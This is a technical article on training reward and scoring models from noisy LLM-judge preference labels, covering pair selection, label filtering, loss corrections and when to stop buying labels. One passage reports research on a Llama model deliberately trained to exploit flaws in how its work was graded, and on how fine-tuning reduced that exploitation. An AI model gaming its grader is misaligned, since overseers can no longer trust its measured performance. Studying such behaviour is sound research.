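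Labeling more pairs with one judge does not replace adding a second judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows this for benchmarks scored by a language model. Adding test items reduces the uncertainty from the choice of items, but not the uncertainty from disagreement between judges. The same reasoning should apply to a scoring model trained on one judge's labels, which learns that judge's peculiarities more precisely as labels are added.

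A team can use several judges without making more calls. If it divides the pairs among five judges at random, with one call per pair, the scoring model will learn something close to their average preference. This keeps the advantage of labeling new pairs over relabeling the same ones, but it doesn't remove an error that all five judges share.

### Choosing pairs for the information they give

Most teams pair texts at random. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, ask whether a better choice of pairs could save labels. They study DPO and choose the pairs before anyone labels them. They prove that, with enough labels, the shortfall from the best possible model is at most a constant times

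tr(I Σ⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of labels and tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Σ describes how the texts in the labelled pairs differ from each other, and I describes which differences matter for the model's output. A lower bound has the same form, so no training method can escape this dependence on the pairs.

If the features of the texts are unrelated, the trace is the sum of each feature's importance divided by its average squared difference in the labelled pairs. Suppose clarity has an importance of 4 and humour an importance of 1, and the two squared differences must add up to 1. An even split gives 4/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 10. The best split is two-thirds for clarity and one-third for humour, which gives 4/(2/3) + 1/(1/3) = 9 and so needs a tenth fewer labels. If the two texts in every pair are equally funny, the humour term is infinite, because you can't learn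 how much humour matters from any number of such labels.

The best choice of pairs depends on the finished model, which doesn't exist yet, so Han and colleagues use the starting model instead. In one test, they chose one pair from eight film-review continuations for each of 175 prompts. In another, they chose 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. In both tests, training on the chosen pairs gave better results than training on an arbitrary selection. The theory assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and neither test used a language model to label the training pairs.

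Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, derive a rule that takes costs into account. The best probability of labelling a pair is proportional to

√(variance of the label × influence on the ranking / cost),

where influence is the squared effect of that preference on the final scores. A pair that costs four times as much should therefore have half the chance of selection. In simulations with a fixed budget, the rule lowered the average squared error of Bradley-Terry scores from 2.97 to 2.86 (in hundredths), a difference well within the uncertainty of the experiment.

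The rule was designed for ranking a fixed set of chatbots. Its weakness with noisy judges is that it would collect many labels on pairs where the judge is guessing, because random guesses produce labels with the highest possible variance.

### Close pairs and best-of-N pairs

A simpler method is to label the pairs whose answers the current model scores most similarly. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, generated eight answers to each of 20,000 instructions and calculated the score gaps implied by a model trained with DPO. They then trained the model further on labels for the pairs with the smallest gaps, the pairs with the largest gaps, or random pairs. The pairs with the smallest gaps gave the best results, followed by random pairs and then those with the largest gaps.

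In one series of experiments, which added pairs in order from the smallest gap to the largest, adding the last 5,000 made the model worse. The current model already agreed with the labels on 61% to 63% of large-gap pairs, compared with 54% to 55% of small-gap pairs, so it had less to learn from the large-gap pairs. However, the labels came from a gold scorer, so by definition none of them were wrong.

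*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies a common way to produce clearer pairs, which is to generate N answers and pair the best one with either the worst or a random other answer. A larger N makes the best answer's advantage easier to learn, but it also concentrates the labels on comparisons with the very best answers, leaving few between middling ones.

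They therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when a language-model judge makes them cheap. In a test with chatbot answers, a reward model trained on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The smaller set required twice as many generated answers (32,768 compared with 16,384).

If the judge can only compare two answers at a time, finding the best of 16 in a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons, so 2,048 pairs would need 30,720 judge calls. That is nearly four times the 8,192 calls for N = 2. Pukdee and colleagues put the number of comparisons at log₂(N), which is 4 for 16 answers, but that is the number of rounds. The theory also assumes that the winner is the best answer. With a flip rate of 20%, the best of 16 answers survives all four rounds only 41% of the time, although the winner will usually still be better than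 a random answer.

### When a noisy judge spoils close pairs

A label gives the most information about the score gap when the two scores are exactly tied, and if labels flip at a constant rate, the advantage of labeling close pairs is even greater. But real judges make more errors on close pairs, so the usefulness of those labels depends on what determines the judge's verdict.

Suppose a judge adds 2 points to whichever text comes first, so it picks the first of two equal texts 88% of the time. If the team shows each pair once, in a random order, a label on an exact tie provides 0.044 units of Fisher information, and a label on a pair 2 points apart provides 0.093, about twice as much. Without the position bonus, the figures are 0.25 and 0.105. With a bonus of only 1 point, a tie provides 0.155 units and a pair 1 point apart provides 0.147, so close pairs lose their advantage only when the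 position bias is strong.

*SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, similarly warns that human annotators add noise to the labels when they have to choose subjectively between two videos that are about equally good for the same prompt. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' results, in which models trained on near-equal answers often failed to improve on the base model.

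Yang and colleagues' method can still work with a noisy judge, because the gaps come from the model being trained. A small gap shows that this model can't tell the two answers apart, but the judge may be able to do so easily, and such pairs are the most useful to label. As the model improves, more of the small gaps will be between answers that are about equally good, and the judge's verdicts on them will depend more on position or wording. A team can check for this by showing the judge a few hundred of the selected pairs in both orders. If most of the verdicts change with the order, pairs with somewhat larger gaps are better to label.

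## Filtering, softening and correcting noisy labels

After collecting labels, a team can still change what the scoring model learns from them. Filtering removes suspect pairs, softening makes the training targets less certain, and correcting changes the loss so that the effects of randomly flipped labels cancel out on average.

### Keeping verdicts that survive a swap

A common filter is to show the judge each pair in both orders and keep the pair only if the judge picks the same text both times. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), this left 307 of 382 pairs. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas applied the same filter in *From Weights to Words* (2026) before fitting Bradley-Terry scores to options such as films and wines.

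Suppose a judge sees 1,000 pairs, 400 close and 600 clear, in both orders. On the close pairs, it picks the same position twice on 200, the better text twice on 150 and the worse text twice on 50. On the clear pairs, it picks the same position twice on 30, the better text twice on 510 and the worse text twice on 60, and in all 60 mistakes the worse text is the longer one. If the judge saw each pair only once, in a random order, about 225 labels (22.5%) would be wrong. The filter removes the 230 pairs on which the judge picked the same position twice, which leaves 110 wrong labels among 770 (14.3%).

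The labels are now more accurate, but close pairs have fallen from 40% of the data to 26%, which matters if the scoring model has to choose between similar texts. The judge makes every remaining error in both orders. All 60 length mistakes remain, and their share of the labels has risen from 6% to 7.8%.

The filter also stretches the scores. If the two verdicts are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model, a text that wins 60% of single verdicts wins both with probability 0.36 and loses both with probability 0.16. It therefore wins 69% of the pairs the filter keeps, and its log-odds double from 0.41 to 0.81. The log-odds double for every pair of texts, so the ranking doesn't change, but the predicted probabilities become overconfident. Recording a disagreement as a label of 0.5 avoids this and keeps the information that the texts are close. This method works less well for a judge with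 a strong position bias, whose verdicts may change with the order even when one text is clearly better.

Agreement between different models can catch errors that a single judge makes consistently. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a language model on a selection of its own solutions to maths problems. Selecting solutions that matched the model's own most common answer raised accuracy by 1.5 points. Selecting those that matched the consensus of other models raised it by 4.5 points, close to the 5.5 gained by using the correct answers for selection. Preference labels may benefit less, since judges from different developers often make the same errors.

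### Pairs that the trained models reject

Scoring models can help identify suspect labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs, each in a different order. They defined a pair's preference strength as the score of the answer people chose minus the score of the one they rejected, averaged over the ten models. It was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even though they had been trained on the opposite label.

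The team then had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. Its labels matched the originals for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54.4% of the pairs with strength near zero and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength.

Next, they split the training pairs into tenths by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Flipping the labels in the two lowest tenths made them useful training data.

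The below-chance result follows partly from how the team chose the pairs. The lowest tenths contain labels that contradict the pattern in the rest of the data, so a model trained only on them learns the opposite pattern, whether or not those labels are correct. GPT-4's disagreement with the labels is better evidence that they were wrong, although GPT-4 and the reward models may share some preferences, such as for longer answers.

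Flipping a group of suspect labels works well only if nearly all of them are wrong. If 84% are wrong, flipping leaves 16% wrong, but if only 60% are wrong, it leaves 40% wrong. When the two responses in a pair are nearly tied, a label with a 40% chance of being wrong carries only 4% as much information as a clean one, so removing such pairs instead of flipping their labels loses almost nothing.

### Softer targets

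Some teams collect soft labels from the judge, as QuRating did. Label smoothing instead softens hard labels that have already been collected, by changing every 1 to 1 − α and every 0 to α. With α = 0.1, the loss for a single pair is lowest at a score gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so pushing the two scores further apart raises that loss.

Wang and colleagues found label smoothing useful even for labels that were probably right. When they trained a reward model on only the 10% of pairs with the highest preference strength, the training loss soon fell to nearly zero while the validation loss rose. Smoothing slowed the fall in training loss and improved the model's performance.

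However, smoothing adds to the effect of random flips on the scores instead of undoing it. If a text wins a share q of the labels, smoothing changes its average target to α + (1 − 2α)q, just as random flips at rate α would. In the earlier example with 20% flips, a true gap of 2 shrank to 0.99. Smoothing with α = 0.1 shrinks it further, to 0.77. Smoothing helps because it discourages the model from memorising individual labels.

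The validation labels can hide this benefit. In the full training runs, the ordinary reward model did better on the original validation labels than models trained with flipped or smoothed labels, but its performance fluctuated more on labels checked by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues concluded that this model was fitting noise shared by the training and validation labels.

### Rewriting the loss

A corrected loss can remove the shrinkage if the flip rate ε is known. Let d be the score of the labelled winner minus the score of the labelled loser, and let loss(d) = ln(1 + e^(−d)), the usual logistic loss. The corrected loss is a function, corrected(d), whose average over random flips equals the loss on the clean label.

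Let g be the score gap in favour of the clean winner. The label is right with probability 1 − ε, which gives d = g, and wrong with probability ε, which gives d = −g. The corrected loss must therefore satisfy

(1 − ε) × corrected(g) + ε × corrected(−g) = loss(g).

The same must hold when the other text is the clean winner:

(1 − ε) × corrected(−g) + ε × corrected(g) = loss(−g).

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, eliminates corrected(−g). The remaining factor on the left is (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε, so

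corrected(d) = [(1 − ε) × loss(d) − ε × loss(−d)] / (1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.333 × loss(d) − 0.333 × loss(−d). Suppose the text preferred by the correct label scores 1 point more than the other text. The ordinary loss is then 0.313 for a correct label and 1.313 for a wrong one. The corrected loss is −0.020 for a correct label and 1.647 for a wrong one, so its average is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, the same as the ordinary loss for a correct label.

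The correction moves the targets outwards from 1 and 0, here to 1.33 and −0.33, whereas label smoothing moves them towards the middle. It restores the true score gaps on average, so the gaps add up again. It would also fix the reversed ranking in the earlier example, where the model placed text A above the better text D.

The correction increases variance. It multiplies the difference between the losses for a right and a wrong label by 1/(1 − 2ε), which raises it from 1 to 1.67 in this example. The variance caused by flips therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 25 at 40%.

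A flexible model can also overfit the corrected loss. Since loss(−d) equals loss(d) + d, the corrected loss at ε = 0.2 simplifies to loss(d) − d/3, which has no lower limit. A model that can memorise each pair can keep reducing the loss by widening the gap in favour of every labelled winner, even when the label is wrong. Training for a single pass or stopping early is therefore more important with the correction than without it.

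### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

The correction depends heavily on the assumed flip rate. The table shows the score gap the correction gives with unlimited labels when the true gap is 2 and the true flip rate is 20%.

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 0.99 |
| 10% | 1.30 |
| 20% | 2.00 |
| 25% | 3.10 |
| 30% | No finite value |

It is safer to underestimate the noise rate than to overestimate it. An estimate that is too low corrects only part of the shrinkage in the score gap, while one that is too high exaggerates the gap. At an estimate of 30%, the average target exceeds 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

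Estimates of the flip rate can differ widely even for a well-studied dataset. For HH-RLHF, Wu estimated 10% to 15%, while Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used label-error detection software that flagged 39%. The 39% figure is probably too high, because the method treats each answer as simply good or bad, and a bad answer can still be correctly preferred to a worse one.

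Correcting with the right average flip rate is not enough if the rate varies by pair. In the earlier example, the rate is 10% on four-fifths of the pairs and 60% on the rest, which averages 20%. With a true gap of 2, correcting at 20% overshoots on the pairs with 10% flips, and again there is no finite fitted gap. On the pairs with 60% flips, the fitted gap is −0.31 without correction and −0.52 with it. A correction that uses one flip rate widens the fitted gaps but never changes which text in a pair is preferred.

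### Dropping labels during training

Two methods from 2026, from teams that share several members, deal with error rates that vary from text to text. Both train reward models on single answers marked good or bad, so neither has been shown to work on pairs.

Pan and colleagues published theirs, SelectiveRM, in May. It needs no clean labels and combines filtering with training. A fixed language model first turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers have similar numbers. At each training step, the current reward model predicts a rating for every answer in a batch. The method then matches the batch's labels to these predictions. The penalty for matching one answer's label to another answer's prediction is larger if the answers differ in content or if the label and prediction disagree.

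Optimal transport is the problem of finding the matching with the smallest total distance. The standard version must match every label, including wrong ones. SelectiveRM uses partial transport, which matches only a fixed share of the labels and leaves out those that would add the most distance. For example, if a clear explanation of fractions is marked bad but the model predicts good ratings for it and for similar explanations, matching its label would add a large distance, so the label is probably left out of that step. The best share to keep was roughly 1 minus the flip rate, so the method still requires a rough estimate of that rate.

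To test SelectiveRM, the team turned the ratings in three public datasets into good and bad labels, flipped some of the training labels and kept the test labels clean. They measured R², the share of the variation in the test labels that the model explains. Compared with plain training, SelectiveRM raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. A version that ignored the similarity between answers and considered only whether labels and predictions disagreed achieved over four-fifths of each gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from dropping labels that were hard for the model to fit.

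Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if the noise has patterns like those in clean data. If a judge marks every text about schools as good, those labels are consistent, and the reward model learns to predict them. The method would then keep the wrong labels and might drop the few correct ones that contradict them.

### Estimating error rates from a few clean labels

*CleanRM*, from October, estimates how likely each answer's label is to be wrong and then corrects the loss. It uses a small set of clean labels, which made up 5% of the training data in the experiments.

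A small network reads an answer and predicts two error rates: μ, the chance that a good answer gets a bad label, and ν, the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. The method then replaces the label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, with

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

If both rates are 0.2, the good label becomes 1.33 and the bad label becomes −0.33, the same targets as in the pairwise correction. If μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3, the values are 1.17 and −0.5. The bad label moves further because few good answers receive it, which makes it more trustworthy than the good label.

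To train this network, the method compares the adjusted labels with the clean ones, again using optimal transport. It changes the predicted error rates until similar answers have similar labels in the two sets. It then trains the reward model with the corrected loss, using each answer's own error rates μ and ν. If both rates equal ε for every answer, this loss is the same as the standard corrected loss derived above.

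The test used the same three datasets as SelectiveRM's test but a different way of adding errors, so the plain results differ. The table shows R² on clean test labels. TrainRef, the strongest competing method, also uses the clean labels.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Correction with one error rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
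| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The negative figure means plain training on HelpSteer did worse than predicting the average label for every answer. Correcting with a single error rate achieved between a quarter and just over half of CleanRM's gain, so estimating separate rates was worthwhile when the errors varied.

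The comparison with plain training favors CleanRM because the plain model had no clean labels. CleanRM's lead over TrainRef is 0.01 to 0.05. The main comparison also omits a model trained on the clean 5% alone, which would show how much the noisy labels add.

The clean labels let CleanRM correct some systematic errors that SelectiveRM would keep. If a judge rejects most good answers on one subject but rarely accepts bad ones, a few clean labels on that subject can reveal the high μ. However, the method assumes that μ and ν add up to less than 1 for every answer. If a judge is wrong on 60% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, μ and ν add up to 1.2, and the method can't represent the error. A clean set of a few hundred labels may also contain no labels for a rare subject.

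*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each label is correct from the labeller's reliability and the model's current prediction. Suppose a labeller is right 80% of the time and the model gives the labelled winner a 5% chance of being the better response. The label is then correct with probability (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 17%, and training uses that number as a soft label. Adding RE-PO to DPO and similar methods raised win rates on a chatbot benchmark by up to 7 points. Unlike rDPO, a version of DPO with a standard correction for label noise, RE-PO doesn't need to be given the flip rate in advance. But if the model has learned a judge's mistake, RE-PO will treat the mistaken labels as reliable. *When Human Preferences Flip* proposes a flipping-aware DPO, which uses features such as length to predict the chance that each pair's label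 was flipped.

### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

Most researchers who publish a label-cleaning method test it under conditions they chose themselves. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 existing methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They cleaned four public preference datasets, with no artificial errors added beforehand, trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset, and scored the trained models' answers with a separate reward model. The table gives average scores for three ways of flagging suspect pairs. Scores are comparable only within a column.

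| Flagged pairs | Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o disagrees with the label | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o disagrees with the label | Flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Lowest preference strength | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Lowest preference strength | Flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
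| Most of six reward models disagree | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six reward models disagree | Flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing flagged pairs usually worked better than flipping their labels. Five of the flagging methods were tested with both removal and flipping on the four datasets, giving 20 comparisons. Removal had the higher average score in 16 of them, and flipping did worse than no cleaning in 17. Those 17 cases include the preference-strength method on HH-RLHF, where Wang and colleagues had found that flipping helped. The two results measure different things, since Wang and colleagues tested reward models trained on the flipped pairs alone.

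Yeh and Li suggest that many flagged pairs have problems that flipping the label can't fix. They read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, and both answers were generic or made up. Some of the flagged labels were correct.

Removing pairs on which most of six reward models disagreed with the label gave the highest score on all four datasets, and no other method improved on uncleaned data on all of them. When Yeh and Li repeated the test with four other language models, removing such pairs still raised the average score for all four on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Across all five models, it raised the average score for three on UltraFeedback and only two on HelpSteer2. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, and the gain for Llama-3-8B was smallest there, so labels from language models may benefit less from this filtering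 than human ones.

They report that removing 20% to 30% of pairs works best, but the average scores don't support a fixed range. Across two methods and four datasets, the best share to remove was 10% in four of the eight cases, 20% or 30% in three, and 40% in one.

Some differences between methods may be due to chance. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs on which all six reward models disagreed with the label lowered the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing the larger set on which most of them disagreed raised it to 8.48. It is hard to see why removing the smaller set would do so much harm unless results vary greatly between training runs. The reward model used for scoring may also share preferences with the six used for filtering. As Yeh and Li point out, nobody knows which labels were wrong, so the benchmark can't show how many good labels each method removed.

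### When a weaker model's labels worked better

Replacing doubtful labels with a stronger model's can be counterproductive, as Africa and Mani found in a small experiment published in June 2026 in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained to exploit flaws in how its work was graded. Fine-tuning it on answers chosen from its own output reduced the exploitation. They then tested the effect of replacing some of those answers with another model's.

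| Answers replaced | Change in exploitation, 8B source | Change in exploitation, 70B source |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −19.5% | −24.9% |
| 25% | −27.8% | −11.7% |
| 50% | −39.0% | −2.4% |

These must be relative changes, because the original rate of exploitation was only 22.78%. Neither run in the first row had any answers replaced, yet their figures differ by 5.4 points, which gives an idea of the chance variation. The trend across the other rows is larger than that. The paper describes the weaker source as the instruction-tuned 8B model in one place and as the base model in another.

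The result is only weak evidence about judges, because the "labels" were whole answers for the model to imitate. Africa and Mani suggest that the larger model's answers may have been too unlike the smaller model's own, or too uniform. A preference label records only which of two existing texts the labeller preferred, so the labeller's writing style can't cause the same mismatch. The experiment also measured one kind of misbehaviour in one model, not the accuracy of scores. The result is a reason to train on a sample of a stronger judge's labels before replacing the whole set, but not a reason to choose a weaker judge.

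## Deciding when there are enough labels

A team that buys labels in batches has enough when the next batch would cost more than the improvement is worth. Suppose it has n labels and is considering b more. It should stop if

v × E[U(n + b) − U(n)] < C(b).

U(n) is the true quality of the final result with n labels, such as the quality of the documents a filter keeps. E[...] is the expected value, v is what one unit of quality is worth to the team, and C(b) is the cost of labelling the batch, retraining the model and testing it.

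The team can calculate C(b), but it can't observe U because nobody has the true scores. The expected gain also depends on how many of the judge's errors are random and how many are systematic, which the team doesn't know either.

### What teams watch instead

In practice, teams track a measurable quantity and stop labeling when it levels off. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of methods for choosing which examples to label, lists two traditional versions of this rule, stopping when gains on a validation set fall below a threshold and stopping when the model's predictions stabilize.

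The easiest measure to compute is the loss on held-out judge labels, which shows how closely the scoring model copies the judge. This loss can level off too early if new pairs reuse old documents, as may have happened with Edu-QuRating. It can also keep falling after more labels have stopped being useful, because the scoring model is copying the judge's biases more exactly.

Agreement with humans on held-out pairs is a better guide to quality, but it can seem to level off while the ranking is still improving, as in Licht and colleagues' grandstanding task.

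A reward model's accuracy can also keep rising after the language model trained with it has stopped improving. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on sets of answers with known correct choices, then used 17 of them to train language models. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced language models of similar quality. A team that kept labelling until its benchmark score levelled off could have paid for labels that raised accuracy by almost 19 points without improving the language model.

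A team can also train several scoring models on different samples of labels and check whether they rank texts the same way. This test measures only random variation, so labels from a judge with a strong length bias can pass it early, and Xu and colleagues showed that more comparisons alone won't expose the bias. The test can also lead a team to collect more labels than it needs, because nearly equal texts may keep swapping places long after a filter's selection of documents has stopped changing.

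The final result is the measure closest to what the team cares about, but it can stay flat as the first labels are added. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a small classifier learned from a few labels and then labelled the remaining pairs to train a language model, whose win rate began to rise only after the classifier had 100 labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* shows that either the labels or the strength of selection among answers can limit the gain, so the result can also be flat because the team selects too weakly.

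Final results based on human ratings can mislead in the other direction, leading a team to keep buying labels when the model isn't improving. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which training on human preferences raised human ratings of a model's performance by 9.4 points while its true performance fell by 1.8.

### A published stopping rule

Liu and colleagues give an explicit rule for preference data that language models and people label together. They suggest stopping when another million curated pairs raises the average benchmark score by less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points.

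The size of the batch matters as much as the threshold. In their experiments, the fourth round of curation raised the reward model's score from 78.8 to 79.0, and the fifth raised it to 82.0. A team that applied the 0.3-point threshold to each round would have stopped at 79.0 and missed the final score of 83.0. The eight rounds produced about a million pairs in total. If the rounds were equal in size, the fourth round's gain of 0.2 points is about 1.6 points per million pairs, so a team following the rule as stated would have continued.

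A flat curve may also mean that one kind of label has stopped helping. When Liu and colleagues removed human guidance and relied on language models and a reward model, scores levelled off at 74 to 75. The right response would have been to change how the labels were made.

In their budgeting example, they suggest spending $50,000 on 50,000 human-checked pairs at 50 cents each, 500,000 guided AI labels at 5 cents each, and several million more pairs at 1 cent each. But the first two items already cost $50,000, which leaves nothing for the third.

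Other rules solve narrower problems. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) stops asking for comparisons once the estimated probability that it has chosen the wrong winner is low enough. This works for finding the best of a fixed set of options, but a scoring model also has to handle texts outside the set. *SCOPE* (2026) controls the quality of labels but not their number. It limits the expected error rate among the verdicts it accepts from a judge, provided that new pairs resemble those used to set the limit.

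### Does a more accurate reward model give a better language model?

The stopping formula requires the quality of the final result, but accuracy is much easier to measure. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts that quality. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each reward model as the gold scorer for the other nine, which gave 90 pairings.

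For each pairing, they used the reward model both for best-of-N selection and for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that trains a language model to earn higher scores. They then calculated the improvement from using the reward model as a fraction of the improvement from using the gold scorer directly.

Accuracy's rank correlation with this result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still give quite different results. With PPO, rewriting more of the test prompts weakened the correlation, so a check set should contain prompts like those in the final use.

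They also tested how to divide a fixed number of noisy pairwise comparisons among the prompts in the test set. For best-of-N, ranking more answers to fewer prompts worked better than comparing two answers to many prompts, although when the total number of comparisons was small, the advantage soon faded as the number of answers grew. For PPO, extra answers gave no clear advantage. The experiment was about testing a reward model, so it doesn't show how many labels are needed to train one.

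Wen and colleagues also calculated what accuracy should imply if a reward model's score were the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. They solved the equation numerically, but it has a simple form:

accuracy = ½ + arctan(σ_r / σ) / π,

where σ_r is the standard deviation of the true scores and σ that of the noise. On average, a fraction σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²) of any rise in the reward model's score is a real improvement. At 75% accuracy, the two standard deviations are equal and half of the rise is real. At 77%, the fraction is 56%, so a gain of two points can matter. Some of the reward models departed from this curve, probably because their errors were not independent noise.

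In later studies, how well benchmark scores predicted results depended on how the reward model was used. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers, the models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. With PPO, the decent reward models all did about equally well, but results fell sharply when the reward model and the language model being trained had started from different models, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score.

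In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. They explain why a reward model's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it works in reinforcement learning. Training mainly makes answers more likely if they score above the language model's current average, so an error usually does little harm if the bad answer still scores below that average. Giving a mediocre answer a low score can even help, because it stops the language model from settling on that answer before it finds a better one.

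A modified version of the accuracy measure does not count a ranking error when every rejected answer scores below the average. It usually predicted the final result better than the original measure did, but the correlations remained below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

A team deciding how many labels to buy is closer to the situation in Wen and colleagues' experiment, because its scoring models share a starting model and differ mainly in their labels. But that experiment flipped labels only at random. If a scoring model learns a judge's bias more precisely from extra labels, accuracy may predict the final result less well.

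A judge with good overall scores can still be bad at picking the single best answer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that used only about 20 different scores, so answers often tied and the choice among them was effectively random. It recommends testing a judge on the same best-of-N task it will be used for.

### How many human comparisons a check needs

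If a scoring model agrees with people on a share p of n randomly chosen pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a margin of 2 points at 75% agreement,

n = 1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 1,800.

The gains from adding later labels are often smaller than the margin of error. In Licht and colleagues' tasks, going from 2,000 pairs to the full dataset raised agreement by only one or two points. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many human comparisons.

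A comparison of two scoring models is more precise when both are tested on the same pairs. Most pairs are easy or hard for both models, so both are right or both are wrong, and those pairs cancel out. If exactly one model is right on a share D of the n pairs and the difference in accuracy is δ, the 95% margin of error on that difference is 1.96 × √((D − δ²)/n). The table assumes 75% agreement and a D of 10%, and leaves out δ² because it is tiny.

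| Margin of error | Pairs to measure one model | Pairs to compare two models on the same pairs | Pairs per model if each has its own test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 points | 1,800 | 960 | 3,600 |
| ±1 point | 7,200 | 3,840 | 14,400 |
| ±0.5 points | 28,800 | 15,400 | 57,600 |

A margin of error of 1 point is still not enough to detect a 1-point gain reliably, because the measured gain will fall below the margin about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 7,800 shared pairs.

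Testing on shared pairs can still give an inconclusive result. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges on the same items but could not tell them apart in 16 of 21 comparisons on graded scales.

A team can sometimes get a more precise estimate than human labels alone would give by adding judge verdicts and correcting them for the judge's measured error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works out when this is the case. The method is risky for testing a scoring model that learned from the same judge, because the model and the judge are likely to make the same mistakes and the correction may not account for that.

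### A plan from start to finish

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team wants to score explanations of school science. A judge call costs 0.3 cents, a human comparison costs $1, and new texts are free.

In a pilot, the judge compares 1,000 random pairs in both orders, which costs $6. Its verdict changes on 16% of the pairs when the order is swapped, so at least 8% of labels would be wrong if each pair were judged once in a random order. Since texts are free, the team decides to label each new pair once, in a random order.

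To check the judge, the team spends $1,800 to have people compare 1,800 pairs that it keeps out of training. The judge agrees with people on 80% of the pairs. Among the 360 disagreements, the judge chooses the longer text 190 times and people choose it 170 times, a difference that could easily be chance. If the judge chose the longer text 260 times instead, the team should change the prompt or the judge before buying more labels.

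**Nested training subsets.** The team buys 32,000 labels for $96. It trains one model on the first 4,000, another on the first 8,000, and so on. Each set contains the smaller ones, which reduces the differences between models that come from drawing separate samples.

| Labels | Human agreement | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 70.0% | – |
| 8,000 | 72.0% | 2.0 |
| 16,000 | 73.3% | 1.3 |
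| 32,000 | 74.1% | 0.8 |
| 64,000 (predicted) | 74.6% | 0.5 |

The prediction comes from the curve 75.6 − 5.6 × (n/4,000)^(−0.62), which fits the four results to within 0.1 points. The close fit is misleading because the results themselves are uncertain. If exactly one of the last two models is right on 10% of the check pairs, the margin of error on their difference is about 1.5 points, so even the measured gain of 0.8 points could be chance. Measuring the next gain to within half a point would take about 15,400 human comparisons and cost $15,400, compared with $96 for the labels being tested.

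The team can save work by looking only at cases where extra labels would change what it does. Whether there are enough labels then depends on what they will be used for.

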